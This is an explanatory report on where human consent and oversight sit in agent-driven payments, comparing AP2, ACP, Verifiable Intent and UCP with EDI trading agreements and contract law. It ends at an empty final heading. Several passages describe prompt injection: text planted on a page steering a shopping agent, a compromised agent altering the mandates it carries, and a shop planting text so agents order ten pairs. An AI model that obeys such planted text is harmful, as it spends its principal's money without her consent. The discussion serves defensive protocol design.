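# Human consent and oversight in payments and trades between software agents

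## How software agents buy and sell, and where a person can step in

Agentic commerce is trade in which software picks goods, agrees terms or pays on behalf of a person or a firm. The software is an *agent*, usually a program that runs on a large language model and can operate websites and other programs. The person or firm it acts for is the *principal*. Online payment developed around a person looking at a page and clicking "buy", and much of the practice on who authorised a payment relies on that click. When an agent pays, the person either gives approval at some other point or does not give it at all. Since 2025, technology companies and card networks have published a series of protocols (shared rules for the messages that computers exchange), which differ considerably in where they place this approval.

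Consider a small purchase. A buyer wants a limited-edition gold sneaker, women's size 9, which a shop will release overnight. Before bed she tells her shopping agent to buy one pair from that shop for no more than $200, confirms with a fingerprint, and goes to sleep. At three in the morning the shoe appears at $199. The agent fills a cart and pays, and she wakes to a receipt. The shoe, the price and the ceiling come from sample files in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025. (The sample permission lapses after an hour, so a real sleeper would need a longer one.)

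Several other parties have to cooperate. The merchant sells the shoe and may have an agent to answer the buyer's. A wallet provider, which AP2 calls the credential provider, keeps the buyer's cards. A payment processor collects the money for the merchant, over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, from the issuing bank that gave the buyer her card. One company can fill more than one of these roles. AP2 adds a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary deterministic code on which the buyer reads and signs. It bars language models from running that screen because it assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message steers a model as though the user had typed it. AP2 therefore treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a possible attacker.

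### Signatures, hashes and tokens

A *digital signature* is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that it has not changed since. The central record in AP2 is the *mandate*, which is digitally signed and states what a principal has authorised an agent to do. A *verifier* is a party that checks a mandate before acting on it. It replies with a *receipt*, a signed message that accepts or refuses the mandate.

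A signature identifies the key that made it, which may not belong to the buyer. AP2 lets a wallet sign with the buyer's own credential, but it also lets the company behind the agent sign with the company's key after collecting her consent on its screen. The agent company signed the sample permission for the shoe. A merchant who checks that signature has some evidence that the buyer agreed, but it is the company's word rather than her own signature.

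A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The usual function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and in practice any change to the input gives a different output. The shop writes up the final order (item, price, shipping, returns policy) and signs it, and the hash of that signed order goes into both the record the merchant checks and the one the wallet provider checks. The wallet provider learns the payee and the amount, but sees a 43-character hash instead of a description of the shoe. In a later dispute, anyone who holds both records can recompute the hash and confirm that this payment belonged to this order. Because a shop's catalogue is finite, someone could try to identify the purchase by hashing every likely order and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires enough randomness in the signed order to make guessing useless.

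A *payment token* stands in for a card number and works only within set limits. In Stripe's conference talk *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, the engineer Steve Kaliski issued one seller a token that had a $25 limit and expired after a month. The seller's $25 charge went through, but when Kaliski raised the charge to $50, Stripe declined it. Because Stripe enforces the limit, a confused or manipulated agent can't change it. The limit restricts only the amount, however, so an agent could still use the token to buy the wrong book.

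All of this will still be necessary as models improve. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation body that works on open agent standards, cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three agentic commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak checks in the payment flow and worked whichever model the shopping agent used.

### Who sees what, and who can refuse

AP2 deliberately splits the information about a purchase, so that each party gets roughly what it needs for its own check. For the overnight shoe, the division looks like this:

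| Party | What it sees | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The limits she signs; the final order only if she is present | Declines to sign |
| Shopping agent | Her request, the merchant's offer, the cart, a masked description of the card | Does not propose the purchase |
| Merchant | The order, and her limits on items and sellers that bear on it | Rejects the mandate, or calls her back to confirm |
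| Wallet provider | Payee, amount, card, payment limits, and a hash of the order | Withholds the payment token |
| Payment processor | The token, the payment mandate, and the same hash | Declines a payment that does not match the order |
| Card network and issuing bank | The payment details, possibly with a signal that an agent took part | Decline, or demand that the buyer authenticate |

The split also helps prevent the merchant from charging up to the $200 ceiling. The ceiling is in the payment record, which the agent hands over only after the merchant has fixed its price, so the merchant can't see the limit beforehand unless the agent reveals it while bargaining. The drawback is that no single verifier sees everything. The wallet provider would approve a $199 payment for the wrong shoe, and relies on the merchant to catch the mistake.

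Merchants can also refuse more crudely, by blocking agents from their websites. Many websites already do this because automated traffic looks like scraping or fraud. AAIF describes two attempts to fix the problem. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard led by Cloudflare, lets an agent sign its web requests. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on it so that the agent can also declare whether it is browsing or trying to pay. Both identify the agent, but identifying it does not establish that its principal agreed to the purchase.

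### Where a person can act

A *consent hook* is a point in a protocol where a transaction cannot proceed unless a person approves it, either then or in advance. An *oversight hook* is a point where a person can see, stop, question or undo what agents do, whether or not approval was needed. The shoe purchase goes through standing permission, search and negotiation, checkout, payment, delivery and, if something goes wrong, dispute. Some of these stages have more hooks than others.

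The buyer gives standing permission while she is still awake. Under AP2, the agent must repeat back what it understands her to want, and she confirms it on the trusted surface. If she is about to fall asleep, this may be her only consent hook. The agent then searches and negotiates. AP2 offers her almost nothing at this stage because it doesn't cover how an agent finds and chooses products. What she can watch or stop depends on the company that runs the agent. AP2 recommends, but does not require, that such companies notify users and let them manage live permissions.

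At checkout the merchant signs the final order. If the buyer were present, she would approve that exact order, which would produce a *closed mandate*. Because she is asleep, the agent closes the mandate itself, under the *open mandate* she signed earlier, which holds only her limits. If the merchant cannot tell whether the order fits those limits, it can return an error and bring her back to decide. This is called a *step-up*, a demand during a transaction that the person return and approve or authenticate. The issuing bank can also force a step-up at the payment stage through 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for checking that the cardholder is really there. Other refusals need no human. If shipping had added two dollars, the $201 total would have exceeded the ceiling, and the wallet provider would have had to decline the payment.

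After payment, she can read the receipts and, in the sample order, has thirty days to return the shoe. A return is one form of *reversal*, which means undoing a completed transaction. If she disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what she and the other parties each saw. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others.

An approval along this path is meaningful only if the person knows what will happen, has a real chance to refuse, and can affect the outcome. The sleeping buyer's limits are fairly effective, since the merchant and wallet provider must both reject an order outside them. But she has less information than one might expect. AP2's limits for an order cover items and sellers, and its limits for payment cover such things as amounts, cards and dates, but none of them covers returns. The thirty-day return policy appears only in the merchant's order, which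 she never saw, and the purchase would still have satisfied every limit she signed if the shop had sold the shoe as final sale. Her chance to refuse depends on when she is asked as well as whether she is asked. A step-up request at three in the morning, for a shoe that sells out in minutes, gives her little real chance to refuse because she is asleep.

### The layers and who runs them

No single protocol covers the whole purchase. Most of the confusion in this field comes from treating as rivals protocols that do different jobs.

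The lowest layer carries messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, lets agents from different makers exchange messages and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects a model to outside tools and data. The buyer's agent might look up stock through MCP or message the shop's agent over A2A. Neither protocol by itself establishes who authorised a purchase.

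Without a protocol, an agent shopping online has to read a page meant for people, guess which number is the tax, and fill in a form that may reject its input. With the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the agent asks the merchant's system to open a checkout and gets back structured data on items, shipping, tax and total, while the merchant keeps its own software. Google introduced UCP in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April. UCP first covered checkout, payment and orders, then added catalogues and carts in April, and loyalty schemes and support for 3-D Secure in August (Handa, 2026, *Universal Commerce Protocol*). Despite its many backers, adoption was still low in May 2026, when a scan cited by the trade publication PPC Land found UCP files on 26 of more than three million public websites.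 The other shopping and checkout protocol is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. Under its payment rules, set out in OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI passes single-use payment details to the merchant's processor, which then treats the order like any other.

Most mechanisms for consent are in the authorisation layer. AP2 sets out how mandates express a principal's permission and who must check them. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a companion to AP2. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, AP2 governs how parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent governs how they represent and verify it as evidence, so that a bank or merchant can check it without relying on anyone's private logs. Verifiable Intent can also work without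 AP2.

Machine payments cover what agents buy during a job, mostly data and computing services. Coinbase's x402 is named after the long-standing web status code "402 Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price, the agent sends proof of payment, and the server delivers. Payments settle in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, uses the same code but also accepts cards and wallets. In Kaliski's demonstration, an agent bought weather data for one cent. People won't approve one-cent purchases individually, and AAIF observes that the person who set the task may never see a checkout screen. x402 also bypasses the card network and issuing bank, two of the parties in the table that could have refused a payment.

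### What was in use at the end of 2026

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let users buy products inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree explicitly to each step. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that merchants would use their own checkouts while the company concentrated on helping people find products. This put buyers back on the merchant's page to click "buy". OpenAI gave a lack of flexibility as the reason, but people involved in the programme told Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) more bluntly that Instant Checkout had not driven sales. Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent shoppers to its own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Instant Checkout never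 offered unattended buying, so these results don't show how well that would work.

Standards bodies took up unattended payments that spring. According to the news outlet PYMNTS, the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, announced two efforts on 28 April: a working group on how people delegate actions to agents, and further work in its payments group that will draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google gave AP2 to the alliance and released version 0.2, which added payments with no human present, such as buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, has its own effort, called Intent Services. AAIF runs a commerce working group with a chair from Shopify and a co-chair from OpenAI.

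Meta released Muse, a consumer agent that can make payments, in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it checks with the person before a purchase and can pay with a one-time card from Link, Stripe's wallet. PPC Land reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code, found three ways to pay: a Shopify route that most likely runs over UCP, a Stripe Link route, and a browser that types card details into the merchant's form. Each shows the user an approval prompt. On the browser route, though, the prompt exists only inside Meta's software, so the merchant receives a filled-in form with no mandate to check.

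OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, gained a way to pay on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Dots became available to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

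As their makers describe them, neither Muse nor a Dot with ChatGPT Wallet would buy the shoe at three in the morning. The buyer would wake to a request for approval, and the shoe might well have sold out. AP2's documentation works through the overnight purchase in full, but its code samples use mock payment providers, and it still describes fully delegated purchases as something for "the near future". OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of their buying over time, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

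## Standing agreements between firms in electronic data interchange

For decades, firms have bought from each other through *electronic data interchange* (EDI), in which one firm's computer sends orders, invoices and shipping notices to another's in fixed formats, usually with no person approving each message. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model statute for US states, describes in its comments a carmaker that buys parts this way. The carmaker's computer sends an order when the data it receives fall within pre-programmed limits, and the supplier's computer confirms and ships if the order falls within its own limits. Nobody on either side needs to look at the order. The overnight shoe purchase works in much the same way, but the carmaker and its supplier know each other and agreed how their computers would trade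 before the first order.

### One order through the X12 messages

X12, a US standards body, publishes the formats that most North American firms use for EDI. Each kind of message has a number and serves the same purpose as a paper form. Suppose a retailer's stock system detects that pencils are running low and orders 200 from a wholesaler.

The retailer's computer sends an 850, the purchase order. The wholesaler's computer answers with a 997, the functional acknowledgement, which reports whether the order followed the format. X12's *Functional Acknowledgment* states that the 997 "does not cover the semantic meaning" of the data. In one of X12's worked examples, a single 997 answers three purchase orders, the second of which gives a date as 180930 where the format requires 20180930. The 997 flags the date as too short but still marks the order "accepted". This means that the computer could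 process the message, but the wholesaler has not yet agreed to sell anything.

That agreement comes in an 855, the purchase order acknowledgement. If a clerk reviews the order, it is usually between the 997 and the 855. The wholesaler's order system compares the price and quantity with its price list, its contract with the retailer and its stock, and firms commonly set the system to hold a mismatch for a clerk. X12's formats don't require this, so a wholesaler can instead program the 855 to go out automatically, in which case nobody may notice a wrong price until the invoice arrives. TIBCO's software documentation describes another reply, the 824, which can report acceptance, rejection or acceptance with a change.

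If the retailer decides it needs 300 pencils, it sends an 860, a request to change the order. The wholesaler replies with an 865 to accept, reject or modify the change. The wholesaler can also use an 865 to propose a change, which the retailer confirms with an 860. Other messages let a firm review what its machines have done. A firm can use an 869 to ask for the status of an order, and a 517 to check whether the buyer still needs its open orders or to ask the seller to reinstate one that somebody cancelled by mistake.

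An 830, or planning schedule, can express three levels of commitment by the buyer: a forecast alone, a forecast that also authorises the supplier to commit labour or materials, or a release of goods for shipment. If the buyer later cancels, the supplier can claim its costs in an 847, but X12's description requires the claim to be based on the buyer's authorisation to make or buy the material.

### The trading partner agreement

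Two firms give their main consent before the first message, when they sign a *trading partner agreement*, a contract about how their computers will do business. Baum, Boss and colleagues (1990) published the American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* with a long report in *The commercial use of electronic data interchange*. An American delegation had already circulated a version abroad as the UN's *Legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1989). The European Commission's *Recommendation relating to the legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1994) gave Europe its own model agreement.

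Firms that sign the American form declare that they intend their messages to create binding sales, and they promise not to contest a contract because it isn't on paper or signed in ink. An appendix lists the message types that have force, and a message of any other type has none unless the recipient justifiably relied on it. Each firm adopts a code as its signature (its name on the order will do) and must use reasonable security to make sure its messages are authorised. If it doesn't, it may be responsible for unauthorised messages. An optional clause makes each firm liable for the mistakes of the network company that carries its messages. If both use the same company, the sender is liable.

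The form also makes a legal distinction between receiving a message and accepting an order. Under the traditional "mailbox rule", an acceptance can become binding when its sender posts it. The American Bar Association dropped that rule because computers can confirm delivery almost at once. A message counts as received only when it reaches a computer that the recipient has designated, and the recipient must then promptly return a functional acknowledgement. If the appendix also calls for an acceptance document, such as an 855, neither firm is obligated under the order until the buyer's computer has received that document.

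The commentary works through several cases. If the seller acknowledges receipt but never accepts, there is no contract. If the seller stays silent, there is still no contract, but the buyer can claim any loss that the missing acknowledgement caused. If the buyer's cancellation reaches the seller's computer while the seller's acceptance is still in a network mailbox, the cancellation takes effect. The buyer can therefore stop an order until the acceptance has arrived. Automatic acceptance is riskier for the seller, because the law supplies a price if the seller accepts an order that has none.

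The commentary also considers a buyer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and now sends an order for 200,000. The form's rule for garbled messages doesn't cover this order, which is readable but probably wrong. The American Bar Association says the firms can adopt a procedure for the seller to review, confirm or reject the terms before it accepts. The form allows that review but doesn't require a person to carry it out. The association warned lawyers that a computer could send virtually any message without direct human involvement, and advised them to settle what level of approval each message needed. It suggested starting from the firm's existing rules on who could release purchase orders or approve payments. The designated computer could be a terminal on a billing supervisor's desk.

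The standard text sets no price ceiling or maximum quantity. Firms could put such limits in a separate purchase contract or in their own software, where the other side might never see them. AP2's open mandates improve on this by requiring other parties to check the buyer's limits. The trading partner agreement is better on terms other than price, because one of its options has the firms negotiate warranties, delivery and the right to reject goods in advance, whereas the sleeping shoe buyer never saw the returns policy.

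Many firms traded without a standing agreement. Infor's *Trading partner agreements*, part of a manual for EDI software, notes that companies are slow to adopt these contracts and that there is no consensus on what they should contain. When firms had not signed one, their consent depended on their conduct and on general contract law.

### Turning the agreement into settings

A later family of standards, ebXML, put parts of the agreement into a form that software could enforce. The *ebXML Business Process Specification Schema Technical Specification v2.0.4*, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2006, lets two partners describe a business exchange in a shared file. They specify the documents, their order and the checks each one must pass.

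The schema has two acknowledgements. A receipt acknowledgement can cover grammar, sequence and syntax, and an acceptance acknowledgement covers content. In OASIS's example of an invoice, the recipient has six hours to send the first and twelve hours to send the second. Partners can also switch on several other controls:

- **Intelligibility check.** The recipient must confirm that it can read the document before it acknowledges receipt.
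- **Authorisation.** The recipient must check that the sender had authority to send the document. Liquid Technologies' copy of the schema lists this as an optional true-or-false attribute.
- **Non-repudiation.** The parties must keep evidence that would stop a sender from later denying a document, or a recipient from denying its receipt.

A time limit is useful only if both firms know what happens when it expires. Under the schema, a failed transaction is void, and if the exchange of messages breaks down, each firm must restore its records to their state before the exchange. A firm may also send a notice of failure, preferably over a different channel. OASIS strongly recommends the acceptance acknowledgement for binding transactions and warns of "substantial risk" without it, because the firms could have conflicting records of whether a deal exists.

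The schema also uses different patterns for inquiries and purchases. A buyer's inquiry about price and availability normally creates no further obligation, and the seller does not set aside stock. According to Martin (2004), in *Groups*, the committee renamed the attribute "isLegallyBinding" to "hasLegalIntent" during drafting. The new name is more accurate because software can record a firm's intent to be bound, but a court decides whether the firm was legally bound.

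None of these controls guarantees that a person looks at an order. The authorisation check covers whether the sender has authority, which a firm may have given to a computer years earlier.

### Contracts that no person read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has enacted, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms (section 14). This resolved an old worry that automated trades might not be contracts, because a contract requires both parties to intend it and computers have no intentions. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic agent's order to the person or firm using the agent. One of the commissioners' examples is a computer that issues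 a purchase order when stock reaches a set level.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Other law governs the content of the contract. The commissioners wrote with fixed programs in mind and called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. But they foresaw that software might learn and rewrite its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition if it did.

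Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts similarly prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The convention was in force in 18 states by mid-2024, and more than 30 had enacted its main provisions in their own law. It covers cross-border business and excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not apply to the shoe purchase.

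The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The edition that UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide expressly covers systems whose output varies for the same input, as a language model's can. Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, a system's action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to perform it, which a court judges from factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to the user even if the result was unexpected.

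This approach would ordinarily attribute the order to the shoe buyer rather than to the company that runs her agent. The guide distinguishes attribution from liability, and the model law does not affect any claim she may have against the agent's provider.

### When the buyer's own agent makes the mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel an order she placed by mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. The rule suits a shopper who types 1,000 into a web form when she means 100. She must promptly report the error, must not have benefited from what she received, and must return or destroy it as the seller reasonably instructs. Firms cannot remove this right by contract. The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* enacts the rule in that state. Article 14 of the UN convention gives a similar right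 to withdraw the mistaken part of a message.

Suppose the shoe buyer's agent orders ten pairs instead of one. She can't use the right to cancel in section 10, because the commissioners limited it to human error and classed a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error". If the agent worked perfectly and she typed "ten" herself, the section is still unlikely to help, because it covers errors made in dealing with another person's agent, and this agent is her own. She might argue that the agent really belongs to the company that runs it. But the commissioners treated a confirmation screen as a sufficient chance to correct a mistake, and AP2 has her confirm her instructions on one, which makes a mistake less likely but also removes her right to cancel.

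A different part of section 10 may help her more. If two parties agree on a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can cancel a mistaken order that the procedure would have caught. This rule covers both machine and human errors. A court could plausibly treat a merchant's agreed check of orders against a signed mandate as such a procedure. If the mandate allowed one pair and the merchant skipped the check, she would have a good argument for cancelling an order for ten. However, the section concerns errors "in a transmission between parties". The commissioners' example is a buyer's system that turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, which is close to a garbled quantity. An agent that picks a poor shoe within the limits makes a different kind of error, because its order reaches the shop exactly as the agent composed it and would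 pass the check.

Under UETA, the ordinary law of mistake governs errors like that. In the United States, a party that made a mistake alone can generally cancel only if it did not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. The pencil wholesaler has reason to suspect an order for 200,000 because the buyer has ordered 200 at a time for years. A shop that has never dealt with the buyer's agent has no reason to think an order for ten pairs of a limited-edition shoe is a mistake, since the customer may be a reseller.

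Article 8 of the UN model law, which countries may leave out, stops the other party from relying on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming mistakes, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. A shop that planted text on its page to make agents order ten pairs could not rely on such an order, because it would know that the buyer did not expect it. If someone else planted the text and the shop innocently received the order, the buyer would probably remain bound.

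Article 8 also applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a shop could try to exclude it in its standard terms, subject to consumer law. UETA, by contrast, does not let a firm exclude an individual's right to correct her own error. UNCITRAL's guide adds that the workings of an AI system may be hard to explain or trace, which could make these cases difficult to prove.

The error rules therefore give a buyer little protection when her own agent makes a mistake, unless the seller skipped an agreed check or had reason to notice the mistake. In practice, she would more likely rely on a return, a card dispute or a consumer's right to withdraw from the purchase, all of which depend on other rules.

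### How far the analogy goes

EDI shows that trade can work without a person approving each order, but it is limited evidence for unattended shopping because its firms usually knew each other, could negotiate terms beforehand and had a trading history against which an odd order stood out. As recently as its work on the model law, UNCITRAL found that firms used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and for deals under agreed frameworks. An agent shopping on the open web may deal with a merchant only once. Platform rules can partly replace a negotiated agreement, and the model law recognises procedures that both sides accept by joining a platform, but a shopper who accepts a platform's terms has not negotiated them as a carmaker would.

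*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a newer set of contract terms for firms, still being drafted under the European Law Institute. The institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft, but in 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

The fixed vocabulary has partly survived in the structured fields of UCP and AP2. The problem arises earlier, when the agent turns a person's sentence into those fields. A stock system generated an 850 from a stock count and a reorder rule, whereas an agent may have to produce an order from "get me something nice for the wedding". That order could be correctly formatted and still be wrong, and a format check like the 997 would not detect the error. Agents that fill in web forms through a browser lack even the shared format.

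The largest loss when a firm replaces a fixed program with an AI agent is predictability. A fixed program gives the same output for the same input, so a firm can test its reorder rule before switching it on, and approving the rule comes close to approving the orders that follow from it. UNCITRAL's guide notes that AI systems can carry out actions to reach a set objective, rather than simply perform actions set in advance. A buyer who approves an objective hasn't approved every way of reaching it. The law can still attribute the order to her, but the idea that her intention comes from programming the machine is much less convincing when she wrote one sentence to a model that somebody else built.

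Several EDI mechanisms don't depend on a known partner or a simple program, and agent protocols could use them. An agent should be able to ask for a price without any risk of placing an order. Acknowledging that a message arrived should never count as agreeing to its terms, and under UETA an electronic acknowledgement of receipt does not by itself prove that the content received matches the content sent. The signed receipts in agent protocols raise the same issue. A buyer could keep the right to cancel until the seller's acceptance reaches her agent, and an unanswered order could lapse at a stated time, with both sides' records restored to their earlier state. The graded commitments of the 830 would also help with larger purchases, where a person may want to let an agent reserve something but not buy it.

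The check on the 200,000 pencils is harder to copy because it relied on a seller that knew the customer's habits. In open agent commerce, the wallet provider or bank is more likely than the shop to have that history. Under AP2, though, a wallet provider could question an unusual charge of $1,990 but could not see that it was for ten pairs of the same shoe.

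## Approving one exact purchase

If the shoe buyer is awake when the shop releases the gold sneaker, she can see the final order before she pays. Her agent still searches and fills the cart, but the price, shipping and returns policy appear on her phone, and no money moves until she approves them. AP2 calls this case "human present". Her approval produces a closed mandate, which covers that one order.

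### From the signed order to the receipt

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns each check in this flow to a particular party. For the shoe, the steps are:

1. The agent fills a cart and goes to checkout. The shop writes up the order, signs it and asks for a mandate.
2. The agent asks the wallet provider which cards the buyer has and picks one.
3. The agent drafts two records for her approval. The checkout mandate contains the shop's signed order and a hash of it. The payment mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash.
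4. The trusted surface displays the content of both. The buyer reads it and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint.
5. The trusted surface signs both mandates and hands them back to the agent.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the cart as it now stands, then asks its payment processor to collect the money.
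8. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order. It signs a payment receipt, and the shop signs a checkout receipt.

The buyer can end the purchase at step 4 by declining to authenticate. After that, the wallet provider, the shop and the processor can each refuse in turn, and each must return a signed receipt recording the error. The buyer's bank can also demand a 3-D Secure check. AP2 sends that challenge to a trusted surface, such as the bank's app, so that the buyer, not the agent, answers it.

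The shared hash ties the payment to this order, as in the overnight purchase. AP2 gives the example of an adult Holland Lop rabbit sold for $150. A thief who stole that payment mandate could not use it for a different order, because the processor would find that the hashes differ. The buyer's approval also stops matching if the shop changes the order after she has signed. If the shop adds $12 for shipping, for example, the order's hash changes and the agent has to ask her to approve the new total.

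AP2 notes that when the buyer is present, an ordinary web checkout can often replace much of this process, with the trusted surface communicating directly with the shop. The mandates matter more when an agent carries messages between the parties or when the shop wants signed evidence of what the buyer approved.

### Why a language model may not run the screen

AP2 calls a role "agentic" if a language model handles its communications. The merchant, the processor and the wallet provider may all be agentic, as long as deterministic code does their checking. Only the trusted surface must be non-agentic, and no part of its processing may go to a model.

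In step 3, the agent drafts what the buyer will sign. If a model also composed the screen, a single planted instruction could change both the order and its description. The buyer would read "one pair, $199", touch the sensor and authorise ten pairs. A planted instruction can't change how fixed code displays the fields of the mandate.

The agent also carries the signed mandates from one party to the next, so it could alter them on the way. This is one more reason for AP2 to treat agents as possible attackers. The rule includes models that nobody has hijacked, because a model that misreads a page can do as much damage as a hijacked one. AP2's authorisation rules are based on the assumption that even a well-behaved agent needs tighter limits than a person. Once the trusted surface has signed a mandate, any alteration breaks the signature, whether accidental or deliberate.

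In the rabbit sale, the agent's request to the buyer's wallet has two parts. One sets out the confirmation screen, with the shop's name, the total and a small table of items. The other contains the mandates for signing. The agent writes both, so a compromised agent could put a rabbit in the table and something else in the mandates. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the content of the mandates, so a careful wallet would compare the table with the shop's signed order before showing it. A wallet that displayed one part and signed the other without checking that they match would give the buyer very little protection, even if it contained no language model.

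### Who holds the signing key

AP2 gives a shop two ways to decide whether to trust a mandate. Under the *user credential* model, an issuer such as a bank gives the buyer a digital credential in advance, and her wallet signs the mandate with the key tied to it. The shop trusts the issuer to ensure that the wallet signs only after she consents. One credential works with many agents, and the shop does not need a relationship with any of their makers.

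Under the *trusted agent provider* model, the company that runs the agent also runs the screen and signs with its own key. The model is easier to launch because the buyer needs no credential, but each shop and wallet provider must decide whether to trust each agent company. AP2 requires the company to keep the key where its agent cannot reach it or use it without the trusted surface.

In this second arrangement, only the company vouches for her consent, so there is no independent evidence of it. A software bug, an intruder or a dishonest employee could produce valid mandates for customers who approved nothing, and the shop's checks would still pass. With user credentials, an attacker would ordinarily have to compromise individual customers' wallets or the issuer that vouches for them.

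The company also designs the screen on which the buyer judges the choice made by the company's agent. Even with fixed code, it could legitimately put the price in large type and the "final sale" notice at the bottom. AP2 requires that the buyer give informed consent on this screen but does not prescribe its layout.

Agent companies can reasonably reply that shoppers already trust large retailers with a saved card and a one-click button. But such a retailer is selling its own goods, and it deals with the customer's complaint if the charge is wrong. An agent company signs for purchases from thousands of other shops, and those shops and their customers' banks bear some of the consequences. AP2 also allows one company to fill all five of its roles, in which case that company would be running the protocol's cross-checks on itself.

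A shop that wants an independent witness to the user's approval can't rely on the names of the models, because an agent company may also issue user credentials. The shop has to find out who controls the screen that shows the purchase and the key that signs the approval.

### Delegated payment tokens and Verifiable Intent

ACP, the checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, does not use a signature from the buyer. Under OpenAI's payment rules for ACP, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and approves the purchase there. OpenAI then sends the card details to the shop's payment processor with an allowance that specifies the maximum amount, currency, shop, checkout session and expiry time. The only permitted type of allowance is "one_time", and the maximum is the checkout total. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop to complete the sale.

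OpenAI signs its request to the processor and must attach at least one risk signal, such as a score for card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers. The processor can reject the card or the request, and the token should fail if the shop tries to charge more than the total or charge late.

The token limits the possible loss about as tightly as AP2 does and is much simpler, but it ties the payment less tightly to the goods. The session number points to a checkout in the shop's own system, whereas AP2's hash fixes the contents of the order. If the shop swapped a women's 9 for a women's 7 at the same price, the token would still work, and nothing in the payment would show the change. The buyer could complain and probably get her money back, since the shop and its processor still handle refunds and chargebacks.

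Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), always requires a signature from the buyer's own device. It arranges the evidence in layers. In the first, a credential provider signs a record that links the buyer's card to a key on her device and lasts about a year. In the second, that key signs her instructions. The agent adds and signs a third layer only when she has delegated the decision.

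*Immediate mode* uses the first two layers. The buyer reviews the final basket and payment details ("Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", in Mastercard's example), and her device signs those exact values. The approval lasts about 15 minutes, whereas AP2 leaves the expiry time of a closed mandate optional. The record contains no key for the agent. The agent can forward the approval but has no authority to sign anything.

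| Design | What the person sees | Who signs what | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user credential | The order and payment details, on a wallet, bank or phone screen | Her wallet signs both mandates | Buyer, wallet provider, shop, processor, card network, bank |
| AP2, trusted agent provider | The same details, on the agent company's screen | The agent company signs both mandates | The same parties, relying on the company's word that she agreed |
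| ACP delegated payment | The checkout inside ChatGPT | OpenAI signs the request to the processor | Buyer, shop, processor, bank |
| Verifiable Intent, immediate mode | The final basket and payment details | Her device signs both | Buyer, shop, card network, bank |

For a purchase like the shoe, Verifiable Intent and AP2's user credential model give the best evidence that the buyer herself approved this order. They also require the most preparation, because somebody has to issue her a credential before she can shop. That is probably why letting the agent company sign is appealing.

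### What the signature leaves open

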